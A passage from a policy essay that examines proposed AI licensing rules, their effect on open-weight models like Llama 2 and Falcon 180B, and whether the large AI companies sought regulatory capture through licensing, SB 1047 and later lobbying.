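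Some proposals lacked the detail of a draft law. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs a non-profit that demonstrates dangerous AI capabilities to policymakers, had called for government action to prevent "a LLaMA 2", but his call included no threshold or duty to assess. PauseAI, a campaign group, suggested official approval for training runs above a size such as 1 billion parameters. OpenAI's GPT-2, released openly in 2019, would have exceeded that threshold with 1.5 billion parameters.

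| Proposal | Llama 2 70B | Falcon 180B | Could the developer publish the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety, June 2023 | Covered | Covered | Depends on the duties |
| Center for AI Policy, at launch | Covered | Covered | Only with a licence |
| The Future Society, September 2023 | Covered | Covered | No, if it had to be able to recall every copy |
| Center for AI Policy, January 2024 | Not covered | Covered | Not if covered |
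| Center for AI Policy, April 2024 draft | Lowest tier | Registration and monthly tests | Yes, for both, unless Falcon reached the draft's benchmark limit |

The last row shows how much the Center for AI Policy had changed its position. In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1, whose largest version took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, ten times as much as Falcon 180B. The Center for AI Policy's *Meta Conducts Limited Safety Testing of Llama 3.1* (2024) said that the group's draft bill would require registration and basic tests at this level, but a full licence application only at 10²⁶. The group criticised the release, although its own bill would not have required a permit for the model on compute alone. The bill's fast-track exemption would have done little for models like these, because it was meant for specialised systems.

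### Duties that a developer cannot meet after release

According to 1a3orn, The Future Society wanted providers to be able to "retract already deployed models" through roll-backs and shutdowns. Meta could stop offering a model for download and ask other websites to do the same, but it could not delete the copies on people's computers. Testing the model would not help Meta comply, since the duty applies even to harmless models.

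The group also wanted providers to monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour continuously. An open developer can keep testing its own copy and read public reports of misuse, but it cannot see what other people ask the model to do or what abilities they have added by retraining it. Whether this duty amounts to a ban on open release depends on whether "behaviour" means behaviour in the developer's own tests or in use. 1a3orn assumed it means behaviour in use, which is the more natural reading for a rule about deployed models.

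Other duties would be difficult but not impossible to meet. The Center for AI Safety suggested gradual deployment and plans for responding to incidents. A developer could give the model to selected testers for several months before publishing it, and could publish a corrected version if something went wrong, though users could keep the old one. Rules against theft would make sense only until release, when anyone could download the model.

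Larsen (2023), in *NAIAC Public Comment*, proposed that developers should have to show that a model is safe. The regulator would grant a licence if the planned safeguards were adequate for the expected risks. Larsen did not mention open release. The developer of a closed model could have pointed to its filters and its power to ban users. Anyone can strip the filters from an open model, so its developer would have had to show that the model lacked the dangerous ability, even after retraining.

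Llama 2 might well have qualified for a release license. Testers could have retrained it on material about weapons, for example, and measured whether it then helped people more than a search engine would. A licensing office that relied on these tests could have allowed the release of weak models and refused it for strong ones. But the office might not have accepted such evidence, particularly in its first year.

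*Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security License Requirements*, an unsigned memo that seems to date from spring 2023, proposed that companies need a licence to publish a model's parameters, with stricter conditions than for offering access through a website. The licence would apply only to the first publication, because nobody could stop the copying after that. The memo suggested basing the requirement on the number of parameters, and noted that a few dozen models had more than 100 billion. A threshold of 100 billion would have covered Falcon 180B but not Llama 2.

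The memo argues that publication should be treated more strictly because a closed developer can repair its mistakes. Suppose a model turns out to be good at a fraud that costs victims $1 million a day. A closed developer that notices after ten days and blocks the requests limits the loss to $10 million. If the weights are public and criminals use them for two years, the loss is $730 million. For the expected loss to be the same, the open developer would have to be 73 times less likely to release a model with this flaw.

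The case for the rule is much weaker if criminals can already use an equally good open model, because the new release then adds almost no harm and may still add benefits.

### Motives and effects

Astral Codex Ten gave a more charitable account than 1a3orn, writing that most safety organisations had stayed quietly neutral on open weights, and that a few had proposed rules incompatible with them but presented this as collateral damage. The two accounts mostly agree about the rules but differ about the motives behind them. The Future Society doesn't fit the charitable account well, since 1a3orn quotes it calling Meta's release of Llama a "particularly egregious case of misuse".

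In its July 2023 advice on the European AI Act, the Future of Life Institute (2023) proposed a definition of general-purpose AI that applied however a system reached the market, "including as open-source software". An exemption for open models would have let a company avoid every duty by publishing the weights. The definition made open models subject to the law, but whether anyone could still release them depended on the law's other provisions.

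The defenders were wrong that nobody had proposed rules covering existing open models. 1a3orn made the stronger claim that the proposals would have banned those models. This is true of Falcon 180B under the Center for AI Policy's January 2024 position. It is also true of both models under The Future Society's scheme, if "retract" meant what it appears to mean. The claim is plausible but unproven for the Center for AI Safety's proposal.

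### The case for openness

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, set out to review *Frontier AI regulation* and ended up writing a long essay against its whole approach, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023). He compared a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen. He argued that nobody can guarantee such a tool will never do harm, so developers could comply with a law that demands a guarantee only by withholding the model itself and offering a restricted service instead.

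People inside the company would still have the full model and could retrain it, study its weights and use it to build a better one. Howard argued that if AI became as powerful as the safety groups feared, everyone else would have an overwhelming reason to get the same access, either by spending about $100 million on their own model or by stealing one. The rule would then leave the strongest models with large companies, governments and thieves, while the public had nothing comparable to defend itself with.

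Howard thought that open release would make society safer because most people would use the models to create and protect things, and because more experts would be able to find weaknesses. Researchers at Stanford and Princeton had made a similar point in a comment to the Commerce Department, warning that a few closed models could become single points of failure (Stanford CRFM, 2023). Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, published a joint statement on 31 October 2023. Its signatories accepted that people could abuse open models, but argued that openness would allow outside scrutiny, give researchers access and disperse power.

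The argument about research is the strongest of these. An outside researcher cannot examine the weights of a closed model, and the company may change or withdraw the model halfway through a study. Nobody can withdraw an openly released model such as Llama 2. That permanence makes a bad release more harmful, but it also lets other scientists repeat an experiment on exactly the same model years later.

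How well the argument about defence holds up depends on the kind of attack. If an open model finds a flaw in a web browser, the browser's makers can use the same model to find it and send out a fix within days. If a model helps someone design a virus, defenders may need months to make a vaccine, even if there are many of them. Howard proposed protecting the equipment an attacker would need, such as machines that print DNA. This could work against a virus, but the protections would have to be in place before the model was released.

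Howard also wanted the law to regulate the use of models rather than their development, since a model that nobody uses cannot hurt anyone. In *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), Howard proposed that legislators regulate deployment, including use inside a company, but not release. A hospital or a bank would then be responsible for how it used an open model. The rule would do little about a criminal running one at home, who has no reason to comply and may be impossible to find.

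Meta (2024) defended its releases partly on the grounds that its licence terms prohibited a range of harmful uses, though criminals can ignore such terms. Meta also said that it had sometimes decided not to release a tool because the risks were too high. It therefore agreed with the safety groups that some models should stay closed, but disagreed about who should decide.

### The federal report of July 2024

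President Biden's executive order had told the Commerce Department to consult the public about open weights and report back. The department received more than 330 comments, according to Fenwick's *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill* (2024). One came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI. MIRI (2024) predicted that better chips and algorithms would let more developers train models comparable to the closed ones of the day, and that some of those developers would share the weights. On that view, a rule that binds only today's leading companies would only delay the spread of those models' capabilities.

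NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that wrote the report, found that open weights brought less wealthy researchers into the field, took some control of the market away from a few large developers, and let people use a model without handing over their data. It also found possible harms to national security, safety, privacy and civil rights. It concluded on 30 July 2024 that the government should collect more evidence before restricting open models. This was reasonable for the models of 2024, but it meant that any evidence of serious harm would probably arrive after the weights were public.

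### Open weights in late 2026

In July 2023, Howard rated the best open models as equal to the cheaper commercial ones but below GPT-4. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reports that open models now catch up with closed ones within a few months.

Most of the leading open models now come from China, where an American licence does not apply. If Congress stopped an American company from releasing an open model, people could download a Chinese one instead. The licence would burden American developers and delay access for almost nobody. In 2023, when Meta was the main source of strong open models, the same rule would have had much more effect.

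The United States has other, weaker ways to restrict a foreign model. It could require a permit to possess the weights, as the Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft did for the most capable models, and prosecute American websites that hosted them, but careful users could still get them elsewhere. It could also restrict Chinese developers' access to the chips they need, which was Larsen's plan for countries that refused to cooperate. The United States has since loosened its export controls. *The Open Weight Paradox* reports that the Commerce Department told officials in May 2025 not to enforce an export rule that covered some model weights, and that the Trump administration decided that December to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China for a 25% fee.

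The European Union has a stronger claim over foreign developers because anyone who sells an AI system there must follow its AI Act, wherever they are based, as the Centre for Future Generations explains. The Union's code of practice exempts free, open-source models from its documentation commitments unless they pose a systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. A model the size of Llama 2 is therefore exempt, while one the size of Llama 3.1 exceeds the 10²⁵ compute threshold above which the law presumes such a risk. The Union can fine a company that does business in Europe, but it has little power over one that only posts a model online.

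Some recent proposals would let developers open their models in stages. *Beyond the Binary* recommends deciding how much of a model to release based on evidence of its safety, much as a sensible licensing office might have done with Llama 2. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* proposes similar standards for European developers, along with defences against the misuse of powerful models that Europe does not control. These defences resemble Howard's advice to protect laboratories and other sensitive equipment, and they are useful whether or not Chinese companies agree to any rule.

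An international agreement could cover those companies if China joined and enforced it. Thirty countries and the European Union have endorsed a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, according to The Future Society's *Research and Insights*. In November 2026 the group advised governments to start with rules they could verify and to build the means of checking them. Any such check on open weights would have to happen before they were published.

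## The charge that licensing would protect large companies from competition

Many people who defended open models also accused the large AI companies of supporting licences to keep out competitors. This would be a form of regulatory capture, in which a regulator or its rules come to serve the companies it regulates. Licences could shut out small companies even if everyone who proposed them was sincere.

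### Why a company might want to be regulated

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually obtains its own regulation, which works mainly for its benefit. An industry could ask the government for money instead, but new companies would enter the business to claim a share. If the government limits entry, the existing companies keep the benefit for themselves.

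Stigler pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. Truckers were filing more than 5,000 applications a year for new federal certificates, yet the number of licensed carriers had fallen from about 21,000 in 1944 to 16,000 in 1959.

A company can gain from a rule that costs it money. Suppose it sells $1 billion of AI services a year and a licensing rule costs it $5 million. If the rule also stops a rival from taking 2% of its sales, the company keeps $20 million in revenue it would have lost. Even if only half of that is profit, the company comes out $5 million ahead.

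Stigler's statistical evidence was thin. He predicted that American states would license an occupation earlier if its members were numerous and concentrated in cities, but more than half of the relationships he tested were not statistically significant. ProMarket adds that the United States ended much of its regulation of entry and prices in trucking, airlines, natural gas and telecommunications in the 1970s and early 1980s. Industries are often tempted to seek protection from competition, as the theory holds, but many have failed to get or keep it.

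Stigler himself gave two reasons why large companies might fail to win protection through licensing. Occupations with well-organised customers find it harder to get a licensing law because the customers fight it, and AI developers sell to banks and software companies that have their own lobbyists. Small firms also have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the 1959 oil import quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%. An exemption for small AI developers would follow the same pattern.

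In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle explained how sincere reformers and profit-seekers can support the same law. While reviewing proposed regulations for the federal government in the 1970s, Yandle had found to his surprise that industry representatives sometimes wanted to keep costly rules. He illustrated the shared support with laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported them because they disapproved of drinking, and bootleggers because they could sell illegal alcohol while legal sellers were closed. The two groups did not need to cooperate. The Baptists' concern gave politicians a public reason to pass a law that also made the bootleggers richer.

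The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists in Yandle's theory. The theory helps explain why a licensing law might pass, but it does not show that the law is bad. If Sunday drinking did enough damage, closing the bars on Sundays could be worthwhile even though bootleggers would profit.

### How a licence could hurt smaller developers

Some compliance costs, such as hiring lawyers, writing a safety plan and paying an auditor, are about the same for every developer, whether its model is large or very large. Suppose these costs come to $5 million per model. The table shows them as a share of three training budgets, with and without an exemption for cheaper models.

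| Training budget | No exemption | Exemption below $100 million | Exemption below $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| $100 million | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| $1 billion | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Without an exemption, the rule doubles the cost of the smallest project and hardly affects the largest. Exempting models that cost less than $100 million removes the burden on the smallest developer. But a developer with a $100 million budget still pays ten times as large a share of its budget as one with $1 billion, and it is more likely than the smallest developer to become a serious competitor.

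The exemption also makes costs jump at the limit. A developer that raises its budget from $99 million to $100 million would spend $105 million in total, so it might stay just below the limit. Raising the limit to $500 million would spare more challengers, but it would probably have left GPT-4 unregulated. A legislature therefore cannot fully protect competition and also cover every model as capable as GPT-4.

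Delay can hurt a small company more than the paperwork does. Suppose a start-up has $20 million in the bank and spends $4 million a month. During a three-month review of its only product, it would spend $12 million, or 60% of its money. A large company loses more dollars while its chips stand idle, but it can keep selling its existing models.

Companies could also influence the tests that applicants must pass. The law article *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that officials who know little about a technology turn for advice to the dominant companies, which have their own interests. For example, a company might offer the government the tests it already uses and knows how to pass. A rival with a different design might then have to change its model or methods. Under a rule that judged safety by how closely a developer monitored its customers, an open-weight model would do badly even if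 it were harmless.

This kind of influence is hard to avoid because the companies often know most about their models. Half of *Frontier AI regulation*'s lead authors worked at AI companies. Their proposals may still be right, but a government that relied only on such experts would have trouble noticing if a test favoured their employers.

Controlling who may enter the market would protect large companies most directly. Stigler wrote that a licence is an effective barrier because working without one is a crime. In his examples, airlines and truckers needed certificates of "convenience and necessity", which newcomers could get only by showing that the public needed their service. The AI safety groups did not ask for a limit on the number of developers, and a safe model would qualify for a licence however many others were already on sale.

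One of their conditions could nevertheless have worked like the truckers' certificate. Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute wanted developers to show that a model's benefits outweighed its risks. The first model able to help doctors diagnose rare diseases might pass easily. The tenth would add much less benefit and might carry the same risk, though it might also make the service cheaper. An agency that ignored the value of competition could therefore approve the first company's model and reject its rivals'. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft counted an applicant's resources and reputation in its score, which would also have favoured established companies.

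Industries that AI threatens could also capture the regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists education, healthcare, finance, law and the media among the groups that could lose from AI. Stigler observed that producers try to suppress substitutes, as butter makers did with margarine. A medical association might ask an AI agency to keep diagnostic models off the market, which would hurt both large and small developers.

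### Who made the charge in 2023

Soon after Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency, The Economist expressed suspicion in *Why tech giants want to strangle AI with red tape* (2023). In June, Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), published *Why AI Will Save the World* on the firm's website. The essay cast AI chief executives as bootleggers who would profit from "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" protected from start-ups and open source.

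Andreessen repeated the charge on a podcast the next month, saying, "Big companies basically want a government-protected cartel" (Confino, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies'*). His firm would not say which companies he meant. His main precedent was the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which was supposed to deal with banks that were too big to fail but left the largest banks even larger. Those banks already dominated the industry before the law, so their later size does not show how much the law helped them.

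Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, and he sat on the board of Meta, which was giving away its models. The firm had also bought shares in OpenAI, so it had interests on both sides of the licensing debate.

In October, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who runs an online education company and a fund that builds AI start-ups, called licensing a "massively, colossally dumb idea" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). He said some large technology companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open source. Ng's own courses and start-ups benefit from free models. In *Keep Open Source Free!* (2023), he told governments not to pass rules that stifle open-source development. He told a World Economic Forum (2023) panel that he had not expected to spend so much of the year on this argument.

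In a post on 29 October, which DailyAI reproduced, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". He was replying to Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and said that Tegmark and the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were giving the lobbyists ammunition. LeCun did not name Yandle's theory, but his argument fit it, with the three companies as the bootleggers and the three scientists as the Baptists. The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown* notes that Meta itself relied on open models.

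IBM opposed licensing. At the hearing in May where Altman called for an agency, IBM's chief privacy officer, Christina Montgomery, asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI instead. In September, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, argued that licences would raise costs, hurt smaller and open-source developers, and strengthen the leading companies. IBM sells software and services for businesses that use many different models, so it gains when there are more models to choose from.

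The trade group OpenUK, which represents businesses built on open technology, also made this charge. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a study of industry influence on AI policy by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, lists OpenUK's statement with those of Andreessen and LeCun as examples of accusations that seemed to serve the accuser's interests. It also reports a congressional staffer's view that trade associations generally lobbied against any regulation of general-purpose AI.

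The industry was divided. OpenAI and Microsoft supported licensing for the most capable models. Google told the Commerce Department in June that it preferred existing agencies to regulate AI in their own fields, with advice from a central body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, instead of a "Department of AI". In December, IBM and Meta launched an alliance for the open development of AI. The Star's *AI's future could be 'open-source' or closed* (2023) reported that technology leaders all wanted rules that favoured them but disagreed on what those rules should be.

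The supporters had interests as well. OpenAI had the most capable model on the market, and a slow licensing process would have hurt its competitors more than OpenAI, which had already released GPT-4. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and owned the kind of data centres that its blueprint proposed to license. Google was trying to catch up, so it had a reason to avoid a new agency that could delay its models.

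Fortune (2023) recalled an earlier remark by Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, about why the company no longer published details of its work. Sutskever said safety was not yet as important a reason as competition. His remark shows that OpenAI sometimes had commercial reasons for a policy it could also defend on safety grounds, but it does not show that this was true of the licence.

Andreessen extended the charge to people who work on AI safety, arguing that anyone paid to spread alarm about AI was probably a bootlegger. Safety groups do depend on donors who share their worries, and some of those donors had links to the companies. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gave the Center for AI Safety several million dollars, had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Its main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. But a researcher's salary does not depend on keeping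 start-ups out of the market, and most of the groups' proposals would have placed their heaviest duties on OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Three replies

Supporters of licensing usually replied that compute thresholds would spare small firms. Altman told the Senate that he did not want to slow down start-ups or open-source projects, but said they would still have to "comply with things". An economist interviewed by Wei and colleagues thought the worry about barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply" when a training run costs a billion dollars, because the price of the chips already keeps most companies out.

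Whether this reply works depends on the threshold. On the earlier assumptions, an H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second during training and rents for $2 an hour. The rental cost of a run of C operations is then

C ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) × $2

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $139 million, so a $5 million compliance cost would add less than 4%. At the Center for AI Policy's threshold of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a run costs about $4.2 million, and the same compliance cost would more than double the total. At the Center for AI Safety's threshold of 10²³ FLOP, a run costs about $139,000, and compliance would cost 36 times as much as the training, although the group may have wanted much lighter requirements at that level.

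The reply is therefore strong for California's and New York's laws, which set their thresholds at 10²⁶ FLOP, but weak for the lowest thresholds proposed in 2023. It also weakens over time if a threshold stays at a fixed number of operations while chips get cheaper. A threshold set in dollars, or one that applies only to large companies, avoids this problem.

Supporters also pointed to safeguards against capture, such as the conflict-of-interest rules in the Blumenthal–Hawley framework and the limits on hiring from frontier developers in the Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft. Wei and colleagues recommended more technical experts in government and civil society, non-industry funding for AI research, and greater openness about who meets whom. These measures would make it easier to notice a test that favours one company, but they would not reduce the $5 million cost, which would hurt small developers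 even if every official were honest.

The last reply was that an argument can be right even if the person making it stands to gain. If a model can help a beginner make a biological weapon, it is dangerous whether or not a rival profits from a ban on it. Andreessen accepted this in principle, writing that it was not enough to "identify the actors and impugn their motives", and spent most of his essay on the arguments themselves. The same reply applies to LeCun, whose warning about concentrated power could be right even though Meta would benefit if people believed it.

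A company's motives still matter when the public has to take its word. If OpenAI says private tests show that its next model is too dangerous for anyone to release without a licence, outsiders cannot check the claim without seeing the tests. A regulator has good reason to ask who would benefit from licensing, but it is more important to ask OpenAI for the test results.

### California's SB 1047

Most of the 2023 argument was about what companies secretly wanted, but in 2024 they had to take a position on a California bill, SB 1047. Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February, and its sponsors included the Center for AI Safety's political arm and Encode Justice. The final version applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. It also covered fine-tuned versions of such models if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than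 $10 million.

The bill did not require a licence. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to:

- protect it against theft and unauthorised changes;
- be able to shut down every copy under its control;
- write and follow a safety plan, and publish an edited copy.

The developer would also have had to take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing them. It would have had to report any safety incident within 72 hours and, from 2026, get an outside audit every year.

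The state attorney general could sue. For violations that caused serious harm or an imminent threat to the public, the penalty was up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. Unlike a fixed compliance cost, these penalties would have grown with the size of the project. For a first violation, a developer that had spent $100 million on computing could have paid up to $10 million, and one that had spent $1 billion, up to $100 million.

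The bill was therefore a poor way to keep out start-ups, because no known model had used 10²⁶ operations in training and a company able to spend $100 million on one training run was not small. If the large companies had wanted any regulation they could get, we would expect them to have supported the bill.

Most of the large companies opposed the bill. OpenAI wrote to Wiener in August that it would slow innovation and drive talent out of California, and that the federal government should set the rules for frontier models. Google and Meta also opposed it, as did the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose backers included both companies. The investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator campaigned against the bill on behalf of start-ups, although it would rarely have covered the start-ups they had in mind. Both investors feared that Meta would stop releasing large open models for others to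 build on, and that developers of such models would be held responsible for changes other people made to them.

In July, Anthropic asked for changes to the bill, including dropping a planned new state agency and limiting lawsuits filed before any harm had occurred. After legislators made many of the changes, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not formally endorse it. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was building one of the largest training clusters in the world, supported the bill. So did Hinton and Bengio, two of the scientists LeCun had accused of helping the lobbyists.

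The legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, though smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous. He also thought its rules should have taken into account whether a model was used in risky settings. Supporters had included the $100 million limit partly to protect small companies, but Newsom saw the resulting narrow coverage as a defect.

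OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 shows that its support for regulation in 2023 did not extend to a state law with real penalties. It is weaker evidence about the cartel theory, because the bill exempted start-ups. A company that wanted protection from them would have gained little from the bill, and might have opposed it while still wanting a different kind of licence. But by opposing the bill, OpenAI turned down a chance to burden an important competitor. The bill would have put more pressure on Meta's open models than on OpenAI's closed ones, since Meta could not shut down or monitor other people's copies.

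### What the companies lobbied for in 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield AI developers from state laws if they worked voluntarily with the federal government. Google also wanted federal rules to replace state laws on frontier models. In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on most state regulation of AI as part of a budget bill. Amodei publicly opposed the ban, and the Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

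OpenAI's March submission also contained the clearest request for protection from a competitor. It described DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose cheap open models had become popular that winter, as "state-controlled" and suggested that the United States and its allies ban Chinese models that threatened privacy or security. Chinese models raised real security questions, but a ban, which Stigler would have recognised as a kind of import restriction, would also have gained OpenAI customers.

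The companies' leaders then began to spend heavily on elections. Marc Andreessen had accused companies like OpenAI of wanting a cartel in 2023, but in August 2025 his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the founders and funders of Leading the Future, a group of political committees with more than $100 million in promised funding. The group campaigns against regulation and supports candidates who favour light national rules over separate state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act.

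*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) includes Mark Zuckerberg among the founders of that group, but Meta set up its own committees, including one meant to elect candidates friendly to the AI industry in California. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards.

The table shows how the main companies' positions changed.

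| Company | Licensing in 2023 | SB 1047 in 2024 | 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | For | Against | Federal rules instead of state laws; a federal evaluator that could not block models |
| Anthropic | Registration first | Cautiously favourable after changes | Supported SB 53; proposed letting the government block a deployment |
| Google | Existing agencies instead | Against | Federal rules instead of state laws |
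| Meta | Its chief AI scientist against | Against | Committees supporting industry-friendly candidates |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Against | Against | Leading the Future |

Anthropic is the company whose conduct best fits the original accusation. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused it of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks is also a venture capitalist whose firm invests in technology companies.

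Anthropic had endorsed California's SB 53 the month before. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were already publishing the kind of safety framework the law requires, so complying cost them little, while a new competitor above the revenue threshold would have to write one from scratch. One former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law because they avoid new spending while their competitors have to catch up.

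Companies below the revenue limit are exempt from most of SB 53's duties, so the law does little to stop a start-up from becoming a competitor. Anthropic's proposal to let the government block deployments could also delay its own models. A company can sincerely support a rule that also benefits it, and Anthropic's public conduct does not show how much each motive mattered.

### What researchers have found

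Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. None of the experts then worked for a company that developed general-purpose models. The study counted an outcome as regulatory capture only if it went against the public interest and resulted from industry influence. Under this definition, it is not capture when a company persuades Congress to pass a law that serves the public interest, even if the company profits.

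Most of the experts worried that companies would obtain weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed using regulation to affect competition. One, the economist, thought the cost of training made the issue irrelevant. Another said that AI companies did not yet aim to build barriers because they had not found a reliable way to make money. That reason is weaker now that the leading companies have large revenues to protect.

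Most of the influence the experts described was subtler than a request for a licence. Agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials pay attention to, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Ordinary advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13, and control of information, such as keeping details of training data secret, came up in nine. One expert said that companies' own safety policies and voluntary commitments were setting the agenda for regulation, though Wei and colleagues noted that this is not always harmful.

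In Europe, some companies sought weaker rules. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, became an adviser to Mistral, a French AI start-up, and lobbied for a provision in the AI Act that would have exempted the company. Mistral was much smaller than Google or OpenAI, so this kind of influence is not limited to the largest companies. Other companies tried to raise the Act's compute thresholds so that fewer models would count as advanced.

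The study also found that many companies publicly supported regulation but were much less supportive in private. The cartel theory would predict the opposite, because a company that wanted a barrier would press for it hardest in private. However, seventeen interviews cannot show how common any tactic is, and most of the experts did not think American AI policy had yet been captured.

Birhane and colleagues reached a harsher judgment after studying 100 news articles that were either published around three international AI summits or collected by experts. Of these articles, 75 came from Reuters. They found 249 examples of what they call mechanisms of capture. The most common argument against regulation was that it stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 articles. Complaints about red tape were second, appearing in 15.

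These counts are rough. Two people labelled each of the 100 articles, and before they discussed their differences, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35. The 25 articles the experts collected also came from a set chosen because it dealt with regulation and capture. The study did not try to show that any of this activity changed a law, but it does suggest that when companies argue about regulation in public, they mostly argue for less of it.

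Evidence since 2023 supports the charge that large AI companies have used their money and expertise to delay rules, weaken them or bring them closer to what the companies already do, though Andreessen, Ng and LeCun seldom made this version of it. There is much less evidence that the companies worked for a licence to keep out start-ups. OpenAI called for licensing in 2023, when Congress seemed likely to regulate, and stopped when a lighter approach became possible. That fits a company trying to influence rules it expects anyway, or one that changed its mind about the danger or about how much licensing would burden it.

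The companies' conduct cannot show whether licensing would reduce competition, and there is no direct evidence because no American developer has yet needed a licence for a frontier model. If Congress adopted the system in the Sanders–Casar bill, which would start at 10²⁵ FLOP, the smallest run requiring a licence would cost about $14 million under the earlier assumptions. A $5 million application would add more than a third to that cost, but less than 1% to the cost of a billion-dollar run.
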